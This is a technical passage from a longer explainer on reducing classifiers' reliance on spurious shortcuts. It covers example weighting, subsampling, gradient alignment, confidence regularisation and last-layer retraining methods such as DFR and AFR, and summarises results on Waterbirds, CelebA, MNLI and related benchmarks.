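The boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace this result to Soudry and colleagues (2018), who proved it for equal weights, and to Xu, Ye and Ruan (2020), who extended it to any positive weights. Whole-number weights don't change the result because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change which examples are nearest the boundary.

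Byrd and Lipton (2019) found the same effect in neural networks. Without regularisation, weighting the cross-entropy loss made little difference to the final model. Group DRO has a similar weakness, because once every group's training loss is near zero, no group is clearly the worst.

The theorem describes training that continues forever. Margins grow more slowly as the loss falls, so a network can still benefit from the example weights if training stops early. A penalty on large parameters also helps because it keeps the margins finite.

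### Larger networks with the same weights

In their 2020 study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA with inverse-frequency weights and measured worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy). The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test data and 12.4% on training data, so it was too small to memorise every exception. In wider networks, worst-group training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. Average test error fell as width increased, so it did not reveal the problem.

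The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds, where the researchers trained logistic regression on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations. The best model large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of 42.4%.

Subsampling reversed the trend, and larger models had lower error both on average and on the worst group. A large CelebA network trained on a balanced subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, although the subsample contained 3.4% of the training images. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the narrowest network had when trained with weights on all the data (11.3%).

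These experiments are a hard test for example weights because the large models trained until they fitted every training example. But Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' benchmark used worst-group validation accuracy to choose when to stop training, and resampling and subsampling scored almost the same.

### Counting the examples to memorise

Large networks tend to memorise as little as possible, as described in the first section, which would explain why subsampling works where weights fail. Suppose again that the shape rule is right 90% of the time in the cow and camel data. A network that fits every photograph has to memorise the ones its main rule misclassifies.

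| Training set | Photographs | Exceptions to the background rule | Exceptions to the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 2,000 | 100 | 200 |
| All data, equal group weights | 2,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Subsampled to equal groups | 200 | 100 | 20 |

Weighting changes how much each exception counts but not how many there are, so the background rule still requires less memorising than the shape rule. Subsampling removes 1,800 aligned photographs that the background rule classified correctly. It also removes 180 that a model using the shape rule would have had to memorise, so the shape rule now requires less memorising than the background rule.

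Sagawa and colleagues made this argument precise for a linear model. Each input has one core feature, one shortcut feature and many random noise features. With enough noise features, every example has a nearly unique pattern, and the model can correct its prediction for one example by using that pattern without affecting the others. Each correction makes the parameters larger. The maximum-margin classifier is equivalent to the smallest set of parameters that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it avoids unnecessary corrections. If $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of conflicting ones and $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise features, the squared size of the parameters satisfies

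$$\text{shortcut only: } \|\theta\|^2 \le a + \frac{b\,n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2} \qquad\quad \text{core only: } \|\theta\|^2 \ge \frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first expression grows with the number of conflicting examples and the second with the size of the whole training set. When conflicting examples are rare enough, using the shortcut takes smaller parameters.

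The researchers proved that the worst-group error can then be at least two thirds, while a weighted model without noise features stays below one quarter. The theorem requires a very clean shortcut and no more than one conflicting example in about 2,000. Waterbirds has one in 20, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is on the usual datasets.

Simulations with less extreme data support the explanation. With 3,000 examples, 10% of them conflicting, and core features much noisier than the shortcut, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training examples. The largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%. Large size stopped being harmful when the researchers made the groups equal in size, made the shortcut noisy enough, or removed its signal. The two properties to check in a real dataset are therefore how rare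 the conflicting examples are and how much more clearly the shortcut predicts the label than the core features do.

### How a large group tilts the boundary

Discarding data can also help for a reason that doesn't involve memorising. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studied linear maximum-margin classifiers, whose boundary depends only on the most extreme examples of each class. Those examples are usually more extreme in a larger sample.

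Suppose two classes have a single feature with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread, and one class has 950 examples while the other has 50. In a Gaussian distribution, one example in 50 lies more than 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 950 lies more than 3.07. The larger class therefore extends about one standard deviation further towards the other class. The boundary is halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, so it shifts about half a standard deviation towards the smaller class. Cutting the larger class to 50 examples removes the shift, apart from chance variation.

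A uniform distribution has fixed limits, and the most extreme points in samples of 50 and 950 both fall close to them. By the same calculation, the boundary shifts by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so subsampling has almost nothing to correct.

If the classes are equal in size but the groups are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. With Gaussian data, the two large aligned groups spread further towards each other than the small conflicting groups do. If the difference is more than about twice the distance the shortcut moves a group's centre, the conflicting examples no longer touch the margin. The aligned groups alone then determine the boundary, which uses both the core feature and the shortcut. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that ordinary training approaches this tilted boundary in the Gaussian case and that subsampling has a lower worst-group error. With uniform data, ordinary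 training approaches the correct boundary.

The proofs compare subsampling with ordinary training, not with reweighting. Ordinary and reweighted training converge to the same solution on separable data, so the analysis should also apply to a weighted model trained for a very long time. It doesn't apply to a regularised or early-stopped model in which the weights still have an effect.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also left reweighting out of their experiments. They fine-tuned a network on each dataset and compared it with one whose last layer they had retrained on a balanced subsample. They then repeated the comparison using only the four strongest combinations of the network's features. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

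| Dataset | Features | Ordinary training | Balanced subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | all 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | strongest 4 | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA | all 2,048 | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA | strongest 4 | 40% | 83% |

A linear model with four features has little capacity to memorise thousands of images, so memorising in the last layer can't explain these gains. But with so few features, the data may not be separable, and weighting might then have worked equally well. The researchers' histograms show that the groups, unlike uniform data, have tails. The researchers conclude only that the effect might contribute to the success of subsampling.

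Their theory also assumes that all groups have the same spread. But in almost all of LaBonte and colleagues' runs with fine-tuned networks, the features of a class's conflicting group varied more along their main direction than those of its aligned group. This wider spread would offset some of the extra reach that the aligned group gets from its size.

### When a smaller training set does better

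Chatterji and colleagues' minimax result implies that discarding aligned examples may do little harm, and the work on large networks shows that it can improve the model. The choice of which examples to discard matters a great deal, as Fazla and Hashemi (2026) showed in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They trained networks on all of the data and on several 10% subsets. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the shortcut, and UrbanCars contains images of cars. Their version of Colored MNIST has a conflict ratio of 0.5%. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

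| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, balanced by class | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| All, balanced by group | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| 10%, random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10%, random but balanced by group | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10%, chosen by their method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Discarding examples at random made results worse on every dataset, because it left the shortcut as common as before and removed most of the examples that conflicted with it. Training on the balanced 10% subset worked better than balanced training on all the data for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but worse for the other two datasets.

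It may have lost because of the sizes of the groups. On Colored MNIST, even a subset that kept every conflicting image would still be 95% aligned. On MetaShift, the smallest group, cats outdoors, has 196 of the 2,276 training images in the version described in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026). If Fazla and Hashemi's version is similar, a balanced 10% subset would keep only about 57 of those 196 images, even though subsampling should normally stop when the large groups have shrunk to the size of the smallest one.

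Fazla and Hashemi's method needs no group labels. It trains a biased model, then a second model that corrects the first one's predictions, which pushes the second model towards the core features. An example's average loss under the first model measures how poorly the shortcut predicts its label, and its average loss under the second measures how hard its core features are. The method first selects examples that the shortcut predicts poorly. If the subset still has room, it adds examples aligned with the shortcut, choosing a mix of easy and hard ones for a small subset and only the easiest for a larger one.

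The preference for easy aligned examples fits the memorisation account. A hard-to-recognise bird on its usual background is an exception to the shape rule but not to the background rule, so removing it reduces the shortcut's advantage. But such examples may also contain the most unusual versions of the core features, and removing them reduces diversity. In every column, the method had higher worst-group accuracy than group-balanced training on all the data, although its lead on Colored MNIST and MetaShift is small compared with the variation between runs.

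### Balancing classes while fine-tuning

Most practitioners start from a pretrained network, and many have only class labels to balance. As the section on labelled shortcuts described, LaBonte and colleagues found that resampling and loss weighting by class can lose their benefit in long training runs, while subsampling by class can discard too many conflicting examples. The lost benefit is consistent with both the theory of separable data and the researchers' own explanation, overfitting. They deliberately trained without early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times the usual number of steps. They report that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the decline.

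Their remedy subsamples the larger class, discarding part of it, and then resamples the remaining data so that batches contain equal numbers from each class. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Cutting the ratio to 2 to 1 leaves about 111 of the 184 landbirds on water, twice as many as full subsampling by class would keep. Each waterbird then appears twice as often as each landbird, instead of 3.3 times as often.

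A 2-to-1 ratio worked best on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, and a 3-to-1 ratio worked best on CivilComments, with 77.6%. Full subsampling remained best on CelebA, at 74.1%. Keeping all the data and only changing how often each class appeared gave worse results, so discarding data was a necessary part of the method.

Choosing the ratio doesn't require group labels. On all three datasets, choosing by validation accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels, gave the same method and ratio as choosing by worst-group accuracy. This may not work when the model is equally accurate on every class and its failures occur within classes.

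The same study qualifies the finding that large models are harmful. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters, using a suitable form of class balancing for each dataset. Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among those that fitted the whole training set and up to 40 points among those that didn't. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well past the size at which the network could fit the whole training set. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger networks did no better or did worse. Pretraining may make the core features easier to use, which would leave fewer exceptions to memorise. Using a large pretrained network is therefore no reason to avoid weights, but it makes the choice of balancing method more important.

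### Regularisation and early stopping

The simplest way to keep the weights effective is to prevent the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered worst-group error but raised average error in large models. It had little effect on either in models too small to memorise the data.

Regularisation only helps when combined with weights or group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with strong regularisation had very low worst-group accuracy. A network that can't memorise the exceptions has to misclassify them if it uses the shortcut. Those errors add little to the loss when all examples are weighted equally, but large weights on the exceptions make them add much more, which pushes the network towards using the core features.

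Early stopping works in a similar way, but choosing when to stop requires validation data in which the shortcut sometimes fails. Without such data, a method whose accuracy stays stable is safer than one whose accuracy is high only briefly.

### Rebalancing by gradient size

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, measured how the influence of aligned and conflicting examples changes during training. With fixed weights on Colored MNIST, accuracy on data without the correlation rose quickly and then declined. The network had memorised the conflicting images, so their gradients had almost disappeared, while the much more numerous aligned images still produced gradients.

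As before, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the network's probability for the correct label. The researchers' method, gradient alignment, multiplies the loss of every aligned example in a batch by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} (1-p_i)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{aligned}} (1-p_i)}$$

and leaves the conflicting examples unchanged. With $\gamma = 1$, the two kinds of example have equal total influence at every step. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

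In a batch with 3 conflicting images and 253 aligned ones, the network might start by giving every correct label a probability of 10%. A fixed weight of 3/253 on the aligned images then gives the two groups equal total influence, at 2.7 each. Later, the network has memorised the conflicting images and gives their correct labels a probability of 99%, compared with 90% for the aligned ones. Under the fixed weight, the totals are now 0.03 for the conflicting images and 0.30 for the aligned ones, so the aligned images have ten times as much influence. Gradient alignment would restore the balance by lowering their weight from 0.012 to 0.0012. This stops the aligned images from pulling the network steadily back towards the shortcut, although it doesn't undo the memorisation.

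The table compares fixed weights with gradient alignment. Both methods use the same automatic detector to find the conflicting examples. The table gives either the average accuracy over groups or the accuracy on test data without the correlation, at the best point in training and at the end. The conflict ratio is 5% for Waterbirds and 1% for the other datasets, and the researchers balanced the classes in Waterbirds and CelebA.

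| Dataset | Fixed weights, best | Fixed weights, end | Gradient alignment, best | Gradient alignment, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 84.2% | 67.4% | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 40.9% |
| Waterbirds | 82.7% | 77.2% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 80.5% | 89.5% | 87.4% |

Fixed weights are 1 to 4 points behind gradient alignment when both are at their best point, and 7 to 17 points behind by the end of training. Gradient alignment's advantage is therefore mostly that it doesn't need a well-chosen stopping point. The best-point figures are optimistic for both methods, because finding that point requires unbiased data that a practitioner may not have.

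The advantage is also large when conflicting examples are scarce. With 30 of them in Colored MNIST, about three per digit, ordinary training scored 14.1%, fixed weights 22.9% and gradient alignment 53.9%. In this test, the researchers specified which images were conflicting for both weighting methods. A detector would have little evidence for identifying them at that ratio.

### How strong to make the weights

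Another option is to raise the weights to a power. An exponent of 1 leaves them unchanged, a smaller one makes them more equal, and a larger one shifts more weight to the small groups. Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested exponents from 0.9 to 2.1 and found that worst-group accuracy was highest at about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA and MetaShift. Above those values, training became less stable, and the researchers suggest that the model overfitted the small groups.

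They describe the best settings as moderate, but all three are stronger than the original weights. If those weights were inverse frequencies, an exponent of 1.2 in the cow and camel data would give the conflicting photographs 64% of the total weight. An exponent of 1.8 would give them 91%, and the background would then usually predict the wrong animal.

The experiment may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only about 94,000 additional parameters, which limits how much the model can memorise. They also used group DRO, which adjusts the weights further. In the linear regression example from the previous section, the best weights were weaker than full balance because the main risk was noise from a small group. It is therefore worth starting with an exponent of 1 and trying both higher and lower values.

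### Losses that keep the weights active

Wang and colleagues argue that the weights fade because of the shape of the loss and not because of the size of the model. Logistic loss and cross-entropy shrink exponentially as the margin grows. They propose a loss that shrinks more slowly, like a power of the margin:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\big[m-(\beta-1)\big]^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } m \ge \beta$$

Below $\beta$, the loss can be any function that joins smoothly at $\beta$ and keeps the whole curve convex and decreasing, such as a scaled logistic loss. For large margins the weighted loss is about $w/m^{\alpha}$, so a weight has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$. This division has the same proportional effect at any scale, whereas under logistic loss a weight subtracts a fixed amount from the margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow.

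On separable data, the linear classifier now approaches the direction of unit length that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

with all margins positive. This depends on the weights. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the boundary has to lie somewhere between two examples with weights of 1 and 19. The sum is smallest when the heavier example is about 4.4 times as far from the boundary as the lighter one. The maximum-margin classifier would put the boundary exactly halfway.

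Wang and colleagues also proved that the new loss can lower test error for linear classifiers trained on two classes of unequal size. If the larger class has $\tau$ times as many examples, weighting the smaller class by about $\tau^3$ makes the error approach zero as the sample grows, under their assumptions about the data. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth in the same setting. At a ratio of 19 to 1, the smaller class's weight would be about 6,900, compared with 19 under inverse-frequency weighting. The proof assumes far more features than examples and doesn't involve a shortcut, so $\tau^3$ is not a general rule. But it shows that weights larger than inverse frequencies can be right when a model fits all its training examples.

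In experiments with neural networks on CelebA and on an unbalanced two-class version of CIFAR-10, the new loss consistently beat weighted cross-entropy, by up to 9 percentage points. It is a reasonable choice when a network has to train until it fits all the data. Otherwise, early stopping is simpler and worth trying first.

### Warning signs during training

Accuracy should be tracked separately for each group, on both training and validation data. If training accuracy reaches 100% on the conflicting groups while their validation accuracy stays low, the network is memorising them. If worst-group validation accuracy peaks and then falls, the weights are losing their effect or the network is overfitting the small groups, and both problems call for earlier stopping or stronger regularisation. The weighted totals of $1-p_i$ for aligned and conflicting examples can reveal the change even without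 a validation set, if the conflicting examples are known or a detector finds them reliably.

Training the same network on a balanced subsample is an additional check that takes little compute. On Waterbirds, the subsample has only 224 images. If the network trained on it does at least as well on the worst group as the weighted network, the other 4,571 images aren't improving the weighted network's performance on that group.

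## Keeping every example in training: softened labels and last-layer retraining

Example weights and subsampling both limit what the network can learn from aligned examples. Two other approaches keep the aligned examples in training. Confidence regularisation gives them softer labels, so the network is still trained to classify them correctly but isn't rewarded for high confidence. Last-layer retraining trains the network normally on all the data, then retrains only the final layer to reduce reliance on the shortcut.

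### How confidence regularisation works

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation for text classifiers. It has four steps:

1. A teacher, which is a network of the same design as the main model, trains on the full dataset in the ordinary way. For every training example, it then gives each class $k$ a probability $\hat p_k$.
2. A biased model that sees only the shortcut scores the same examples. For word overlap in MNLI, its inputs include the share of the second sentence's words that also occur in the first. The probability it gives to the correct label is the example's bias weight, $\beta$.
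3. A scaling formula flattens the teacher's probabilities, more strongly when the bias weight is high.
4. The main model trains to reproduce the flattened probabilities. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

The scaling formula raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power $1-\beta$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$S_k = \frac{\hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

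The main model then minimises the cross-entropy between these targets and its own probabilities, $-\sum_k S_k \log p_{d,k}$. The targets need to be computed only once. The formula has no settings to tune, which is useful because many tests of shortcut reliance come without a validation set.

Suppose the correct label of a sentence pair is "entailment", and the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.90 to entailment, 0.07 to neutral and 0.03 to contradiction. The sentences share most of their words, so the biased model is also fairly sure of entailment, and the bias weight is 0.8. Raising the three probabilities to the power 0.2 gives 0.979, 0.588 and 0.496, which add up to 2.063. Dividing by that sum gives targets of 0.475, 0.285 and 0.240. The table shows the targets for other bias weights.

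| Bias weight | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.191 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 0.340 | 0.331 | 0.329 |

The correct label keeps the highest target at every bias weight below 1, so the main model is still trained to favor the right answer. But when the weight is near 1, the targets are almost uniform and the model learns very little from the example.

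Softened labels produce different gradients from reweighting and from product of experts, which combines the two models' probabilities during training. With softened labels, the push on the main model's raw score for the correct class is $S_y - p_d$, where $p_d$ is its current probability for that class. The next table gives the push for the sentence pair above when the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. Both models split their remaining probability evenly between the two wrong labels. A positive push raises the score.

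| Main model's probability for the correct label | Ordinary training | Weight $1-\beta$ | Product of experts | Softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

When the main model is undecided, all three remedies push about equally hard. They differ most in the last row, where the main model is already confident. Reweighting and product of experts leave its confidence unchanged, while softened labels push it back down towards 0.475. A network that relied on word overlap would be confident about every pair with high overlap, so this push acts directly against the shortcut.

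One weakness is that the true label affects the target only through the teacher and the bias weight. The teacher is trained in the ordinary way, so it may have learned the shortcut too. The bias weight is close to zero on a conflicting example, so if the teacher gets the example wrong, its answer becomes the main model's target almost unchanged. The method therefore depends on a teacher that fits the conflicting examples in the training set.

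### What softened labels gain and lose

Utama and colleagues tested the method on MNLI, FEVER and Quora Question Pairs (QQP), using the language model BERT. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim, and the shortcut is telltale words in the claim. FEVER-Symmetric is a test set in which those words can mislead. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and the shortcut is word overlap. The corresponding test set, PAWS, contains question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. All results are accuracies.

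| Test data | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI test set | 84.6% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| HANS | 61.1% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| FEVER | 85.8% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9% | 61.7% | 60.5% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4% | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| QQP, duplicates | 88.4% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
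| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8% | 49.9% | 19.8% |

Softened labels do best on MNLI. Softened labels and product of experts both gain about 8 points on HANS (the paper's text says 7, but its table gives 8), but product of experts loses 1.6 points on the MNLI test set, while softened labels lose nothing. Softened labels also reduce the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 points to 5.4, compared with 7.7 for product of experts.

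Utama and colleagues attributed the drop in MNLI accuracy to a smaller effective training set, because product of experts gives little weight to examples that the biased model already solves. They found that most of the lost accuracy came from those examples. Adding the biased model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also the poor performance on HANS.

That check is inconclusive because word overlap does predict the label in MNLI, so a model that stops using it should lose some accuracy there even if it has learned everything else it can from the data. Softened labels provide better evidence for the explanation. They achieved the same gain on HANS without the loss on MNLI, so the loss was avoidable, at least on that dataset.

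Other results in the same paper are less favourable to softened labels. On FEVER, a simple reweighting method based on pairs of adjacent words in the claim scored 85.5%, 0.3 points below ordinary training. It scored 61.7% and 66.5% on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, slightly better than softened labels on both, although the difference on the second is well within the variation between runs. MNLI has a second shortcut, in which words in the second sentence give away the label. On a test set without this shortcut, softened labels raised the score by 1.5 points and product of experts raised it by 3.0.

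An ablation also shows that reweighting doesn't have to reduce accuracy on MNLI. Utama and colleagues used the scaled probability of the correct label as an ordinary example weight, without distillation. Accuracy on the MNLI development set was 84.7%, against 84.3% for ordinary training, and HANS accuracy rose to 65.3%. These weights are mild. With three classes, if the teacher ranks the correct label first for every example, all the weights are between one third and 1, and the effective sample size is at least 75% of the data. Distillation without scaling raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so scaling and distillation both contribute to the full method's 69.1%.

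Softened labels fail most clearly on PAWS, where they identify only 19.8% of the non-duplicates, compared with 49.9% for product of experts. Product of experts loses far more accuracy on duplicates, but its average over the two classes is still higher, at 60.5% against 55.4%. Softened labels do badly here because the shortcut in QQP covers so much of the data. Word overlap alone correctly classifies almost 80% of the training pairs, and the bias weight is above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 95% and the bias weight is 0.9, the softened target for that label in a two-class problem is only 57%. More than half of the targets are this flat or nearly so, which leaves the main model little to learn from.

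A small number of conflicting examples can change this. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS examples to QQP's roughly 362,000 pairs, so the additions made up less than 1% of the training data. Softened labels then reached 77.1% on the rest of PAWS, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data. Product of experts reached 93% on non-duplicates but lost much of its accuracy on duplicates.

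Softened labels can also work when the biased model isn't designed for a specific shortcut. To test this on unknown shortcuts, Utama and colleagues trained the biased model on a small random sample and compared all three remedies. On MNLI, softened labels scored 83.9%, reweighting 81.4% and product of experts 80.7%, while ordinary training scored 84.5%. On HANS, softened labels scored 67.7%, about a point below the other two remedies. The trade-off is the same as before, so softened labels are the better choice if accuracy on ordinary data matters most.

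### Do networks already learn the core features?

Last-layer retraining keeps the features a network has learned and changes how it weights them. A typical classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. A network may rely on the background because it never learned to recognise birds, or because its last layer gives the background too much weight even though it can recognise birds well. In the second case, only the last layer needs fixing.

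Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training data | Normal test images | Bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
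| Matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Bird on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognised birds almost equally well whatever the correlation in their training data, even when they had never seen a conflicting example. The researchers found a similar result when they swapped the roles of bird and background. A network trained to name the background scored 77.4% on its worst group when birds were present and 93.1% when they were absent.

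They also found that a network's raw scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. If the two contributions add up, a new last layer can reduce one without damaging the other.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they may have learned to recognise birds there rather than from Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They then fitted a new linear classifier to each network's features, using balanced data, to see whether the features contained enough information about the bottom half to predict the label.

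When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, this classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When they matched in all of them, the original network scored 0% on its worst group. The new classifier still did well on digits and clothes, but not on cars and trucks, the hardest of the three pairs.

A control experiment weakens the evidence that networks learn core features even when the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label. Networks trained only on the top half, which contains the shortcut, had no need to learn about the bottom half. Yet a new linear classifier on their features scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. The network trained on both halves was clearly better only on digits, at 99%, and about the same on clothes and vehicles. Ordinary training therefore seems to learn core features reliably when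 at least a few examples conflict with the shortcut, but not always when none do.

### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on these findings, deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs a small held-out dataset with group labels:

1. Train the network on the full training set in the ordinary way, with every example weighted equally.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
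3. Subsample the held-out data so that all groups are as large as the smallest one.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and average the resulting layers.

The last layer should be refitted on data the network has not seen, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training examples gave significantly worse results. A likely reason is that the network has memorised the conflicting training examples, so their features look easier to classify than those of new images.

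The table compares worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets where the paper reports it. The figures for subsampling and group DRO come from earlier papers.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Subsampling | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 89.1% | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 85.6% | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 68.9% | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
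| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | – | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

DFR beats subsampling by 3 to 6 points on all three datasets where both have results. Both methods use balanced data, but subsampling trains the whole network on it, while DFR learns the features from all the examples and uses balanced data only for the last layer. This suggests that the aligned examples are useful in training.

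The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because DFR also trains on validation data, which the other methods use only to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, so some of DFR's lead comes from extra conflicting examples. Kirichenko and colleagues sensibly argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to improve the model, not just for tuning.

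DFR can't add features that the network lacks. Image networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture more than by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, an ordinary network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%, although refitting on a mixture of normal and altered images limited the loss to 1.5 points.

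### Why refitting helps even on unbalanced data

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar) found that refitting the last layer could help even when group labels were used only to choose settings. This was surprising because the held-out data could be as unbalanced as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) looked for an explanation.

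They first suspected that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point, which mostly reflects the class's largest group. The features of held-out examples would not be squeezed, so a new last layer could learn a better boundary from them. The experiments did not support this idea. The features showed little sign of collapsing within the usual length of training, and the refitted layer approached the maximum-margin boundary extremely slowly. This slow convergence helps last-layer weighting, because the weights can influence the boundary for a long time before their effect fades.

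Group balance was the explanation that held up. Refitting was no better than ordinary training when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set, and much better when the mix was more even. Methods that appeared to need no group information were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by balancing the classes. Last-layer retraining is therefore still a form of reweighting or subsampling, but the balancing affects only the last layer, while the features are learned from the whole training set with every example weighted equally.

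### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) balances the held-out set without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, divide the training data at random, train a network on 80% of it until it fits almost perfectly, and use the other 20% to refit the last layer. Each held-out example gets the weight

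$$\mu_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the first network's probability for the correct label, $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in that class, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

AFR computes its weights from held-out examples, so it doesn't need the careful early stopping that Just Train Twice needs. Even a fully trained network makes the same kinds of mistakes on held-out examples as on test data.

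On Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gives an example whose correct class was predicted with 5% probability about 52 times the weight of one in the same class predicted with 95%. This made the four groups' shares of the total weight close to equal, at 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%. A fifth of the training set has only about 11 waterbirds on land, and AFR still reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%. Those 11 images seem to be enough to determine which of the network's existing features to rely on, though they are too few to teach it what waterbirds look like.

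AFR's worst-group accuracy was 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It takes 6% longer than ordinary training on average, whereas Just Train Twice takes about three times as long. AFR also needs few group labels to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation examples gave it nearly the full gain, while DFR fitted on the same five did worse than ordinary training.

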